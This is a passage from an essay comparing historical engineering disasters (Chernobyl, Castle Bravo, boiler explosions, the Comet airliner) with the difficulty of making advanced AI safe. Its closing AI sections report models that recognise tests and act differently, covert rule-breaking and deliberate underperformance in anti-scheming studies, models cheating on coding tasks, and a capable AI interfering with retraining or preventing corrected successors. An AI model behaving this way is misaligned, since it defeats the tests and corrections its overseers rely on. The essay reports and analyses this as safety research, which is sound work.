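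The limit of 15 was therefore already too low, and the authorities doubled it after the accident. The IAEA also doubts that this was the right number to monitor. A few rods deep in the core and many rods just inside it can give the same margin, but they do not protect the reactor equally well in the first seconds of a shutdown.

In any case, the operators could not have read the margin in time. A computer about 50 metres from the control desk took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it from some 4,000 measurements, and the computer became unreliable during the test. No alarm went off when the margin fell too low. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events*, calculations made after the accident showed that the margin was down to eight rods at 1:22:30 a.m., 70 seconds before the operators pressed the emergency button.

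### Rods that began by adding reactivity

A length of graphite hung under each absorbing rod. It kept water out of the channel when the absorber was up, so that moving the rod had a larger effect on reactivity. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed out the lower column of water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so reactivity rose at the bottom of the core, while the absorber was only entering the top, where it had little effect at first. The rods moved at 0.4 metres a second, so clearing the water took about three seconds and full insertion took 18. Engineers call this initial rise in reactivity the positive scram effect (a scram is an emergency shutdown).

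Engineers measured the effect in November and December 1983, while starting up the first reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and the fourth at Chernobyl, which later exploded. The start-up teams proposed new rods and a limit on how many rods could be fully withdrawn. The Kurchatov Institute, the project's scientific manager, then warned in writing about a reactor running at half power with one turbine off, where xenon has reduced the margin and an emergency shutdown adds reactivity. "It seems likely that a more thorough analysis will reveal other dangerous situations," the institute wrote. On 25 April 1986, Chernobyl's fourth reactor ran for about eleven hours at half power with one turbine off.

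The chief design engineer told all the RBMK plants about the effect and announced restrictions. He recommended that no more than 150 rods be fully withdrawn and that the rest reach at least half a metre into the core. In the commission's view, even this would have left the lower part of the core exposed. It would also have allowed a margin of three to five rods, below the existing minimum of 15. Nobody imposed the restrictions or changed the rods. The IAEA reports a widespread belief that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur.

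The 1975 accident at the Leningrad plant was an earlier warning. Officials blamed it on a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel, but the experts who reviewed the design afterwards recommended work on a faster emergency system. The plants' managers never learned the real causes, and the operators at Chernobyl did not know what had happened there. The operators had good reason to think that the emergency button would stop the reactor.

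### What started the surge

The test began at 1:23:04 a.m., when the operators cut off steam to the remaining turbine. Four of the eight cooling pumps ran on its power and began to slow. According to the timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, an operator pressed the emergency button at 1:23:40. Three seconds later, alarms showed the power rising too fast and already above 530 megawatts. The log for 1:24 records severe shocks and rods that had stopped partway.

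Specialists disagree about what set off the surge. One explanation is that as the flow from the pumps slowed, slightly warmer water reached the core and boiling spread upwards from the bottom, increasing the power through the void coefficient. The other is that pressing the shutdown button triggered the surge and boiling made it worse. The timing of the alarms favours the second explanation but cannot rule out that boiling had already begun. In *Sensitivity Study of the Positive Scram Effect Relevant to the Chernobyl Accident*, D'Angelo (1997) recalculated the first seconds with a three-dimensional model of the core, starting from a power distribution similar to the one the plant's computer had recorded two minutes earlier. His results agreed well with the opening of a simulation annexed to INSAG-7, but they could not explain the excess-power alarms.

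The IAEA considers the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor" and otherwise leaves the question open. It also questions whether the answer matters, since either defect could have destroyed the reactor. Both explanations have much the same implication for what a theory can do, because engineers had measured both effects before the accident, the void coefficient by the 1970s and the rod effect in 1983.

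Dyatlov, who went to prison for four years over the accident, maintained that design faults alone had caused it. INSAG-7 criticises the staff for running the reactor with its incoming water almost at boiling point, which left it very sensitive to any disturbance. He replied in Nuclear Engineering International that the regulations allowed this and that nobody could avoid it, because it happened whenever power rose. If he is right about the regulations, the people who wrote them deserve that criticism.

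The IAEA had dropped several of its 1986 charges against the operators. It accepted that no rule had forbidden running below 700 megawatts or using all eight pumps, and that the operators had followed procedure when they blocked an automatic shutdown linked to the turbines. It still blamed them for changing the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power, and for letting the margin fall below 15.

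The second charge is harder for Dyatlov to answer, since an operator must obey a limit whatever he thinks it is for. But the limit itself was flawed. It required the staff to shut the reactor down once the margin was too low, and with very few rods left in the core, an emergency shutdown was the most dangerous thing they could do. The operators bear some of the blame, but the design accounts for more of the disaster than they do.

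### Castle Bravo's missing reaction

The United States conducted the Castle Bravo nuclear test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives a predicted yield of 6 to 7 megatons (millions of tons of TNT) and an actual yield of 15 megatons, the largest of any American nuclear test. Scientists had miscalculated the yield of a new kind of fuel.

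That fuel was lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, 40 percent of the lithium was lithium-6, the lighter form of the element. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the nucleus splits and produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers, on the usual account, treated as inert. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of attempts to stop a particle collider, attributes the error to a model that omitted lithium-7's part in the explosion. It says that lithium-7 absorbed one neutron, gave off two and became lithium-6, which then served as extra fuel. In other accounts, fast neutrons broke lithium-7 directly into helium and tritium, with a neutron left over. In both versions, the bomb had more usable fuel than the designers had counted.

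Nobody at Bikini could have made up for this gap by following procedures more carefully or reading an instrument sooner. Castle Romeo, a later test in the same series, also exceeded its predicted yield, producing 11 megatons, three times the prediction. *The Black Hole Case* attributes this to the same assumptions.

But *Castle Bravo*, an official history by Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), reports that the test's scientific staff had asked Los Alamos for an upper limit on the yield as well as a best estimate. Los Alamos replied on 18 February that the yield could be as large as 15 megatons, though the designers did not expect that. The task force used the most probable yield to decide how to protect equipment and the maximum yield to decide how to protect people. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had already set the distances for aircraft using his own, higher guess at the maximum,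 and Kunkle and Ristvet think his caution may have saved lives. An upper limit can allow for an error that no one has identified, much as the deliberate exaggerations in the study of atmospheric ignition did.

These precautions did not protect the people of the nearby atolls. Fallout reached Rongelap, Rongerik and Utirik within hours, and about 665 islanders received excessive doses. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that fallout would have reached inhabited islands even at the predicted yield. A later test of 7 megatons produced a cloud almost as high and wide as Bravo's. They also reject the official explanation that the wind changed unexpectedly, because the winds differed from the forecast by only about ten degrees, well within the normal error. The planners had left too little room for an ordinary forecasting error, a separate mistake from omitting a nuclear reaction.

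### Normal and epistemic accidents

Sociologists have two well-known explanations for why accidents happen to competent people. Charles Perrow set out the first in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania. He argued that some systems are both complex, meaning their parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see, and tightly coupled, meaning a disturbance spreads before anyone can step in. In these systems, small failures will sooner or later combine into a large one, even if each part meets its specification. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from the way the system is built.

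John Downer proposed the second kind, the epistemic accident, in a 2011 article about an airliner that lost part of its roof in flight. It happens because a belief that engineers had good reasons to hold turns out to be false. Engineers cannot test every assumption, and no test reproduces the world exactly, so some reasonable beliefs will be wrong. A normal accident depends on a chance combination that is unlikely to recur, but a false belief will cause the same failure again until somebody corrects it. Engineers can use the failure to find the false belief.

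Bravo fits Downer's account fairly well. A single wrong assumption about a new fuel, rather than a chain of small failures, explains the yield, and the error recurred at Romeo. But the assumption may not have been reasonable. Designers who thought 15 megatons possible knew that their model of the fuel was uncertain, and they could have worked more on the reactions they had left out. A strict reader of Downer might therefore call Bravo a known uncertainty that turned out badly.

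Perrow's theory of normal accidents concerns interactions that people fail to foresee, but the Kurchatov Institute had predicted the most important interaction at Chernobyl in writing. The disaster resembles a normal accident only from the operators' point of view. They could not see how xenon, rod positions, water temperature and slowing pumps were combining, and the surge was over in seconds. The Soviet government first gave a similar explanation, blaming an extremely improbable combination of violations. Shteynberg's commission rejected this and concluded that the reactor's properties made emergencies all but inevitable. The earlier accident at Leningrad supports the commission's conclusion.

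Downer's account fits the operators, who had good reason to trust the emergency button, but not the designers, who by the end of 1983 had evidence that the button could make matters worse. Neither theory deals well with the main failure at Chernobyl, which was that some people in the organisation knew about the danger and others had to act on it.

### Five ways for a theory to fail to protect

The two cases contain five separate failures. The last column gives a remedy that people already had or adopted later.

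| Failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The theory lacks a term | Lithium-7 at Castle Bravo, on the usual account | Protect people against the largest possible yield |
| People use it outside its domain of validity | A reactor at 6 percent power, with no measurements below 50 | A minimum of 700 megawatts for steady running |
| Nobody can read the margin in time | A rod count that took 10 to 15 minutes | A display in the control room and a new value every 5 minutes |
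| Knowledge does not reach those who need it | The rod measurements of 1983 | New rods, and instructions that reflect the accident's lessons |
| People do not obey the limit | Running below 15 rods | More fixed absorbers, so that the reactor normally runs with 43 to 48 |

Better physics would have fixed only the first of these. Fixing the second required someone to mark where the measurements stopped and forbid operation beyond that point, which takes no new theory. The other three concern instruments, communication and discipline. Having the five parts of a predictive theory is therefore not enough if the people who hold them do not talk to one another. At Chernobyl, the knowledge was divided among two institutes, a ministry and a night shift, whereas Fermi had made the equivalent predictions and given the orders himself.

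The speed of the repairs shows that little of the problem was scientific. Soviet engineers announced the main technical changes to the RBMK less than six weeks after the accident, and the commission took this as evidence that the engineers had understood the dangers beforehand. The engineers later added a fast shutdown system with 24 extra rods, designed to remove more than 2β of reactivity in under 2.5 seconds. The experts who reviewed the design after Leningrad had recommended work on a faster system ten years earlier.

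## How boilers, aircraft and medicines were made safer without a full theory

The people who made steam boilers safe had very little physics to draw on when they began, unlike the engineers who repaired the RBMK. Boilers are therefore the best historical case for the view that engineers can learn to recognise an unsafe machine without a theory that predicts when it will fail.

### Boilers that burst for unknown reasons

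James Watt's engines ran on steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch (psi). Higher pressure would have made them more powerful and cheaper to run, but Watt opposed it because he expected boilers to explode. His patent expired in 1800. Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England soon designed high-pressure engines, and boilers did explode, as Watt had expected.

In *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1992; reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021), Leveson told this history as a warning to programmers, whose work was beginning to control dangerous machinery. She cites an official American estimate that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097 between 1816 and 1848.

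Engineers responded with safety valves, which released steam at a set pressure, and lead plugs that were supposed to melt if the boiler overheated, but the number of explosions kept rising. Leveson says this was partly because engineers did not understand what went on inside a boiler. They had also assumed that operators would be careful, but the operators were badly trained and could get more work out of an engine by overriding its safety devices.

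In 1830 the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the practical use of science, began to investigate. The U.S. Treasury agreed to pay for experiments, the first time the federal government had funded private research, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. The investigators built a small glass boiler, so that they could watch the water, and a larger iron one inside a brick furnace. They used them to check what steam engineers believed:

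- One reputable engineer held that water touching overheated metal turned instantly into explosive steam. When the investigators injected water into a hot boiler, the pressure fell, and it fell further the more water they added.
- Some people thought that hot iron split water into gases, which then exploded. The Institute concluded that this was impossible.
- Steamboat men in the West believed that only a sudden rise in pressure could burst a boiler. The investigators took one to an abandoned quarry and raised the pressure gradually until it exploded.
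- French law required plugs made of an alloy that melted at a known temperature. The investigators found that steam pressure squeezed some of the metals out, which changed the alloy and made the plug less reliable. Alexander Dallas Bache, who supervised the work, solved this by enclosing the alloy in a metal tube.

A second group, under the chemist Walter Johnson, built a machine to measure the strength of iron, steel and copper at high temperatures.

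This work corrected beliefs that had led people to look for the wrong signs. A captain who feared only sudden surges in pressure, for example, had no reason to worry about a gauge that rose slowly all afternoon. The work still didn't let anyone predict when a particular boiler would burst.

Engineers could calculate the tension in a sound boiler quite easily. For a thin cylinder of radius r and wall thickness t, holding steam at pressure p, the stress in the wall is

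σ = p · r/t

In a boiler with a radius of 20 inches and walls a quarter of an inch thick, a pressure of 100 psi produces a stress of 8,000 psi in the walls. Good wrought iron breaks at around 50,000 psi, so the safety factor (the breaking stress divided by the working stress) is about six. This calculation does not account for flaws in the plate or for rust. But a boiler with a safety factor of six can lose half its wall thickness to rust and still have a factor of three. A large safety factor protects against causes of failure that the designer has not identified, as long as their combined effect does not exceed the margin.

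### Inspectors and insurers

The Institute delivered its reports in 1836 and 1837 and recommended compulsory inspection. Congress did not act until after the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838. It was probably carrying more than 300 passengers, of whom 117 survived. The law that followed required inspections but gave officials almost no means of enforcing them. A stronger law in 1852 set up an inspection service, and steamboat accidents declined. The service did not cover boilers in factories and locomotives.

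Owners and insurers did much to make those boilers safer. *Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* traces boiler inspection to Manchester, where steam users formed an inspection association in 1855 after a disastrous explosion the year before. In 1859 a British company began to combine inspection with insurance. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company followed in the United States in 1866, according to Munich Re's *The history of HSB*. Insurers lost money whenever a boiler they covered exploded, so they had good reason to inspect it beforehand.

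According to Hartford's report for January 1871, available in HackerNoon's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* (2023), inspectors examined 1,030 boilers and found 431 defects. They considered 163 of these dangerous, almost one for every six boilers. They judged 25 of 47 fractures dangerous, but only 10 of 54 blistered plates. The inspectors were recognising unsafe boilers before they failed, without a theory from which to calculate when they would fail.

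Inspection did not prevent every explosion. In 1880, 170 boilers exploded in the United States, killing 259 people and injuring 555, according to Hartford's count in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. In 1905, a boiler explosion at the Grover shoe factory in Massachusetts killed 58. J. F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (2015) reports that a Hartford manager found no carelessness and blamed "a defect that was impossible to discover". Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907.

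The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) helped draft the state's rules, which limited cast-iron boilers to 25 psi, and produced a national code in 1914. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* says that some manufacturers opposed the pressure limits and that several railway managers wanted different inspection requirements.

Britain had enforced high standards earlier than the United States. According to Leveson, boiler explosions in 1905 killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States. The United States had about twice as many people and probably many more boilers, but that can hardly explain a 27-fold difference. A gap in scientific knowledge can hardly explain it either, since engineers in both countries could read the same textbooks.

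### What the science added

Thermodynamics arrived while all this was going on. Sadi Carnot published its founding work in 1824, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, put the theory into its modern form around 1850. It sets an upper limit on the share of heat that an engine can turn into work:

1 − T(cold)/T(hot)

The maximum share of heat that a steam engine can turn into work depends on the absolute temperatures at which it takes in and gives off heat. Water boils at 100°C under ordinary atmospheric pressure and at about 180°C under ten times that pressure. For an engine that gives off its waste heat at 40°C, this increase raises the maximum from 16 to 31 percent. Thermodynamics therefore explained why high pressure could make engines more efficient, but it could not predict where a rusty boiler plate would tear.

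Knowledge about boilers themselves came more slowly. Leveson writes that engineers did not understand how steam forms in a boiler until well after the middle of the century. Research on materials had begun with Johnson's tests in the 1830s, but its results reached ordinary boilers later, as steel plates replaced wrought iron and engineers issued the first specifications for both metals. Brennan dates these changes to between 1860 and 1899 in *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*. The specifications allowed buyers to demand plate of a known strength and inspectors to check it.

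Leveson calls trial and error a very slow way to gather knowledge, and argues that rudimentary science was adequate for low-pressure engines but not for safe high-pressure ones. She also gives a software example of a safety measure that, like the lead plugs, was based on a wrong idea of how things fail. Separate teams write the same program, and the computer uses the majority answer. Engineers borrowed the technique from hardware, where identical parts wear out at random. But programmers tend to make the same mistakes, and several experiments cast doubt on the assumption that the versions would fail independently.

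She did not want to halt the technology either. She recommended keeping designs simple, adding complexity only as fast as experience allowed, and having backups that did not depend on software. A Canadian power company had just licensed a computerised shutdown system for a nuclear plant. The system had about 6,000 lines of code, few enough for engineers to verify. The one proposed for Sizewell B in England had 100,000, which she thought was too many for even the best verification methods.

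### The Comet and a test that misled

In 1952 the de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner in passenger service. It cruised above 35,000 feet, twice the usual height, so its cabin had to hold air at 8.25 psi above the outside pressure. This working pressure, P, was about 50 percent higher than in other airliners.

The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) describes how carefully de Havilland designed and tested the cabin. The rules required a design pressure of twice the cabin's working pressure. The company designed for 2.5 times the working pressure and tested sections of the cabin at twice that pressure. It calculated that the stress near the window corners, averaged over two or three inches, was 28,000 psi, while the alloy could bear about 65,000 psi. The designers thought no method of calculating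 the peak stress was reliable enough, so they did not try and relied on their tests instead. They and the regulator believed that a cabin that survived twice its working pressure would be safe from fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loading.

In 1953, as experts began to worry about fatigue in pressurised cabins, de Havilland pressurised the Comet front section it had already tested thousands more times. The section failed at a window corner after about 18,000 cycles. The company expected a Comet to make 10,000 flights, so the result looked like ample proof of safety.

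On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights, killing all 35 people aboard. The airline stopped its Comet services, and a committee ordered modifications to cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested". The committee thought fire was the most likely cause. It also considered fatigue in the wings, but de Havilland's engineers believed the cabin was sound because of the 18,000 test cycles. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later a second Comet, which had made 900 flights, crashed near Naples and killed 21 people.

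The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory, then put a complete Comet cabin in a tank of water. Engineers pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate the pressure changes of flight, while machinery bent the wings as gusts would. They used water because it hardly compresses; a cabin full of compressed air would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb. The aircraft had already made 1,230 flights, and after 1,830 more simulated flights in the tank, the cabin split from the corner of a window. Measurements then put the stress at the edge of the corner at about 43,000 psi.

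De Havilland doubted that figure. If the stress was 43,000 psi at P, it should have been 86,000 at 2P, and the company's test section would have torn apart. It survived because the alloy stretches before it breaks. At 2P the metal at the corners stretched permanently, and the metal around it took up some of the load. When the pressure fell, the surrounding metal squeezed the stretched spots, so they carried less tension the next time. The strength test had toughened the cabin at the points where an ordinary Comet would crack. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* treats the reuse of that section as the critical mistake. The court thought it was at least part of the explanation, and noted that a stiff bulkhead near the windows might also have altered the stresses.

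Even the tank result needed careful interpretation, because experience suggested that, at such high stress, the lives of nominally identical structures could differ by a factor of nine or more. If the cabin in the tank was one of the strongest, the weakest might fail after about 340 flights. The three failures, at 900, 1,290 and 3,060 flights, fell within that range.

The tank test strongly supports relying on experiment, because it found a danger that calculation and earlier tests had missed. But investigators ran it only after 56 people had died, and they needed a theory of how metal stretches to explain why the first test was misleading. The court recommended more stress calculations as well as tests on complete cabins. From 1956, British rules required a fatigue test on a cabin not previously used for strength tests. Boeing and other manufacturers also built "fail-safe" structures, in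 which other parts take the load if one cracks. Such structures let designers protect passengers without predicting where every crack will start.

### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Since 1962 American law has required drug companies to show in controlled trials that a medicine works, but they do not have to explain how. The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970, and pharmacologists still disagree about its mechanism. Lithium becomes poisonous at doses not far above the useful ones, so doctors measure its concentration in the patient's blood. They typically aim for 0.6 to 1.0 millimoles per litre and worry about poisoning above roughly 1.5. These limits came from experience with patients, and they give doctors a predictive theory in a modest sense without requiring anyone to understand how lithium works.

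Thalidomide shows how such experience can fail. It went on sale as a sedative in West Germany in 1957 and caused severe birth defects in thousands of children before it was withdrawn in 1961. Trials in patients who were not pregnant could not show what it did to a fetus. Tests on pregnant animals became standard in the following years, so regulators could look for this kind of harm decades before researchers identified the protein through which thalidomide causes it.

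### Conditions for learning by trial and error

Five conditions made this kind of learning possible, though none of the three cases met all of them.

| Condition | Steam boilers | Comet | Medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are frequent and survivable | Yes for society: 170 in 1880, with an average of 1.5 deaths | No: each crash killed everyone aboard, though the industry survived | Mostly: early trials expose few people |
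| Units are alike | Partly, once makers adopted standards | Partly: one design, but very different fatigue lives | Partly: identical pills, varied patients |
| Feedback is quick | Partly: explosions are sudden, but corrosion takes years | Only in the tank | For poisoning, but not for birth defects |
| Conditions of use stay stable | Not while pressures were rising | No: new heights and pressures | Mostly, within the approved use |
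| Generous safety factors are affordable | Yes, especially on land, with thicker plates | No: extra metal costs range and payload | For some drugs, but not lithium |

Engineers could sometimes create a missing condition. Testing in the tank simulated years of flying in weeks and made failure harmless, as testing in the quarry had done for boilers. But a staged failure is informative only if it resembles the real one, and the failure in de Havilland's 1953 test did not.

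Hartford's inspectors condemned boiler plates that had not yet burst, which shows that a single boiler can be found unsafe without a theory and before it fails. But the inspectors knew which cracks were dangerous largely because other boilers had exploded, so the claim that only a theory or a failure can reveal an unsafe configuration is closer to the truth for boilers as a class.

### Whether the steam engine is a reassuring precedent

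Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, has sketched a scale of how hard it may be to make advanced AI safe, with the steam engine towards the easier end. An essay in Hyperdimensional, a newsletter about AI, compares developers' ignorance of how their models work to the early history of steam engines. For a long time people knew only that the engines worked, and they arrived at thermodynamics by studying them. The essay suggests that interpretability could play the same role for neural networks, but concedes that the field is still far from doing so.

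The history of steam mostly supports this order of events. Thomas Newcomen's engines were pumping water out of mines a century before Carnot wrote, although Watt did learn about latent heat from the chemist Joseph Black. The history is less encouraging about safety, because the new science explained how to get more work out of steam before anyone properly understood why boilers burst. Soares expects a theory of AI, too, to improve capabilities before it improves safety.

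Critics of the comparison reply that steam engineers could recover from their early mistakes. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769, apparently without brakes, and is said to have driven it into a wall. He could not have learned that it needed brakes from decades of experience with steam pumps, because pumps do not need them. He survived, and later builders could correct the fault. An inventor whose first serious mistake was certain to be fatal would have had to think of brakes beforehand.

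People who find the comparison reassuring can answer that it already assumes mistakes can be corrected. They expect large models to resemble earlier, smaller ones, so that developers can find most problems while the stakes are low. The two sides then agree on how steam boilers became safer, but disagree about whether anyone could try again after advanced AI failed.

The history of boilers is also a reason for some caution about gradual change. A high-pressure boiler was much like a low-pressure one with more steam in it, and Watt correctly predicted that it would be more dangerous. But nobody could say how much pressure a particular boiler would withstand in service, and thousands of people died on steamboats while engineers were learning this.

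## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Fermi could sum up the danger of his pile in one number, k, because everything that affected the chain reaction, including the graphite, the cadmium and the shape of the pile, did so by changing how many neutrons each generation passed on to the next. No known quantity does the same for a language model. The loss is a single number, but it averages over everything the model predicts, so a model with a planted instruction to misbehave on a rare cue can have almost the same loss as a model without that instruction. Training compute and scores on ability tests are no better, because they give some idea of a model's abilities but very little of how it will behave.

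The danger also depends on the surroundings, both for self-heating heaps and for AI models. A ball of powder that is stable at 27°C can ignite at 37°C, but an engineer can calculate this effect because the temperature of the warehouse is one of the terms in δ. Nobody has a formula that includes a model's tools, its passwords and the other models it works with. Operators can at least reduce this part of the danger without understanding the network, by taking away the model's passwords.

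Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page of the companion site, that AI also differs from nuclear bombs because developers can build it without understanding it. Nobody can build a nuclear bomb without understanding it in detail, so the world was safe from one while physicists were still arguing about the basic properties of matter. Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to imagine that physicists could somehow "grow" ever larger bombs while two thirds of the most decorated among them warned of cancer-causing radiation.

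The contrast with the bomb is correct, but the bomb is unusual in that the theory came before the machine. Evans and Trevithick built high-pressure boilers long before anyone properly understood why boilers burst, and explosions killed many people in the meantime. AI is therefore not the first dangerous machine that people have built before understanding how it fails.

### Systems that can recognise a test

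A reactor obeys the same physics under test as in service, but a language model may detect that the situation its testers have written looks artificial. If it behaves differently as a result, the test does not correctly measure how it behaves in use.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, illustrates the problem in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task.) He imagines a space capsule whose software contains a variable called "is_test". It equals 1 in every test and 0 only when astronauts are aboard, and it feeds into many other calculations that nobody can inspect. Engineers could test the capsule a thousand times and still not know how it would behave with astronauts aboard.

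Ordinary machines have occasionally done something similar. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them. Researchers discovered the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust on the road. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, whereas a language model can learn during training to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

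Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, studied it with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They put models in more than 180 artificial situations where they could act covertly, for example by breaking a rule in secret or deliberately doing badly on a test. They also trained models to reason about written principles against such behaviour. After this training, the rate of covert actions by o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent.

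But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. In an experimental training run, the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. The researchers also found evidence that this awareness made the models act covertly less often. Apollo and OpenAI therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

The 20.6 percent figure depends on what a model writes down, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention the possibility and then ignore it. The figure also comes from one experimental run in situations designed to tempt the model, so it is not an estimate for models in ordinary use.

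Anthropic published a comparable figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. In about 13 percent of its conversations with an automated auditor, the model said it suspected it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the activations associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. The two percentages show that developers can no longer assume a model that behaves well in a test will also behave well outside it. They can't be read as a trend, because they come from different models in different situations.

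### What developers can do that Fermi could not

A computer can record every weight and activation in a run exactly, whereas the operators at Chernobyl had to wait at least ten minutes for a single figure, the reactivity margin. Developers can also run the same model a million times with slightly different inputs, and they can often reproduce a failure exactly. Copies of a network are identical and cost almost nothing, while the engineers who studied the Comet airliner had to allow for a ninefold difference in fatigue life between cabins of the same design.

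Developers can also pause training partway through to check its progress, try clever test cases and make changes. Kraus (2025) makes this point in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, against their comparison between training and evolution. No engineer supervised evolution or intervened in it this way.

These advantages apply mainly to failures inside the network. A developer can restore last week's weights but cannot undo what the model has done on the internet since. A million runs of the same artificial test are also much weaker evidence than a million independent trials, because every run shares whatever features let the model detect that it is being tested.

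Intermediate models may be the most valuable of these advantages. Fermi's estimates of the critical layer became more accurate as the pile grew, and AI developers can likewise measure a series of models and use each one to forecast the next. But Fermi knew which reading would fall to zero at the threshold, while developers have thousands of readings and do not know which, if any, would do the same.

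### Whether the danger has a sharp threshold

In their response to the book, Barnett and colleagues ask why anyone should expect a sharp division between AI that is too weak to resist people and AI that can defeat them. They place Microsoft between these extremes, because nobody could easily shut it down but it could not wipe out humanity. They expect AI systems to pass through the same middle ground, where people can see problems and correct them. Kraus also finds no clear reason in the book to expect a sharp division.

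*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, another reply to the book, describes how developers might avoid a large jump. They would train AI agents that reliably follow instructions on research tasks that take a human expert a year. They would then ask these agents to build a slightly more capable successor that is just as reliable, and repeat the process with each successor. No system would have to supervise one vastly cleverer than itself. A commenter objected that the plan assumes, without showing, that the first agents can be made reliable enough. Nobody can do this yet, the commenter said, and models still cheat on programming tasks that take an hour.

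Gradual progress in AI is reasonable to expect, but it does not rule out a threshold. Fermi's team raised k gradually, one layer at a time, and the reaction still became self-sustaining at k = 1. A danger without a threshold could also be severe. The cracks in Comet airliners grew a little on every flight, and this gradual growth did not make the passengers any safer. No existing evidence shows whether the danger from AI has a sharp threshold. Researchers can test by experiment whether networks change abruptly in training, but that is a separate question.

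The argument that humanity gets only one attempt at alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend) does not require a threshold inside the network. Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) ties that attempt to the first point, if there is one, at which AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. Companies could reach such a point by gradually giving ordinary models control of more machinery, with no sudden change in any model.

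### Irretrievability

Yudkowsky wrote of a "first critical try" in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of the difficulties of controlling advanced AI. In his May 2026 essay, he calls the same difficulty "oneshotness" and suggests the alternative "irretrievability" because he thinks critics misunderstand phrases such as "you only get one try". An undertaking is irretrievable if its worst failure leaves no chance to try again. He gives three examples.

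The Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. Its designers had foreseen that it might need repairs, so they had built it to accept new software by radio. On 11 November 1982 engineers sent an update to protect the battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA never regained contact. The designers had been right to provide a means of correction, but it could also fail. AI developers who plan to retrain a misbehaving model depend on a similar mechanism, and a capable model might interfere with it.

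NASA lost contact with Mars Observer in 1993, three days before the probe was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators could not establish the cause, but their best guess was that fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience of earlier probes, understood the chemistry very well and had vacuum chambers for testing, but no test on Earth reproduced eleven months of weightlessness.

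The third example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began to build along its borders in 1929. French commanders expected a German army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would leave time to move troops there. In May 1940 the Germans came through faster than that. France could have learned from a lost battle, but after losing the campaign it had no chance to build a better line. Historians often add that the fortifications did their job by forcing the attack to go around them, and that France's armies were in the wrong place, but France had no second attempt in which to correct that mistake either.

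Yudkowsky concludes that any method for keeping superintelligence safe faces the same difficulty. Developers can learn only from experiments that would not kill everyone if they failed, but the lessons must carry over to systems that could. The stakes themselves make the two cases different, because a system that reasons correctly will know whether it could win. Its behavior when it could not win therefore does not reveal what it would do when it could, just as lending someone ten dollars does not reveal whether they would return a billion.

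He claims only that the evidence from weak systems will not be enough. This is weaker and more defensible than the third premise of the argument set out earlier, that safe behaviour at one scale is no evidence about a much larger one. He says that people did learn something from earlier probes, and that Mars Observer might have failed even sooner with less experience behind it. He also denies ever having thought that people should solve the problem by theory alone.

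Several commenters questioned what irretrievability adds. One asked whether every threat of extinction is irretrievable by definition, in which case the word doesn't distinguish AI from other such threats. The best answer was that an attempt is critical when making it can prevent any further attempt. If astronomers spot an asteroid early enough, several missions can try to deflect it before it hits. A superintelligence could stop people from ever launching a corrected version.

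Another commenter pointed out that both sides in a war have only one attempt, and one of them often wins. Germany's plan for 1940, for example, was a single attempt, and it worked. Having only one attempt makes mistakes harder to recover from, but the chance of failure depends on how hard the problem is and how far real conditions differ from test conditions.

Kokotajlo expects several critical attempts in a row, because each generation of AI would help to build the next. If every attempt fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of getting through n of them is

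(1 − p)ⁿ

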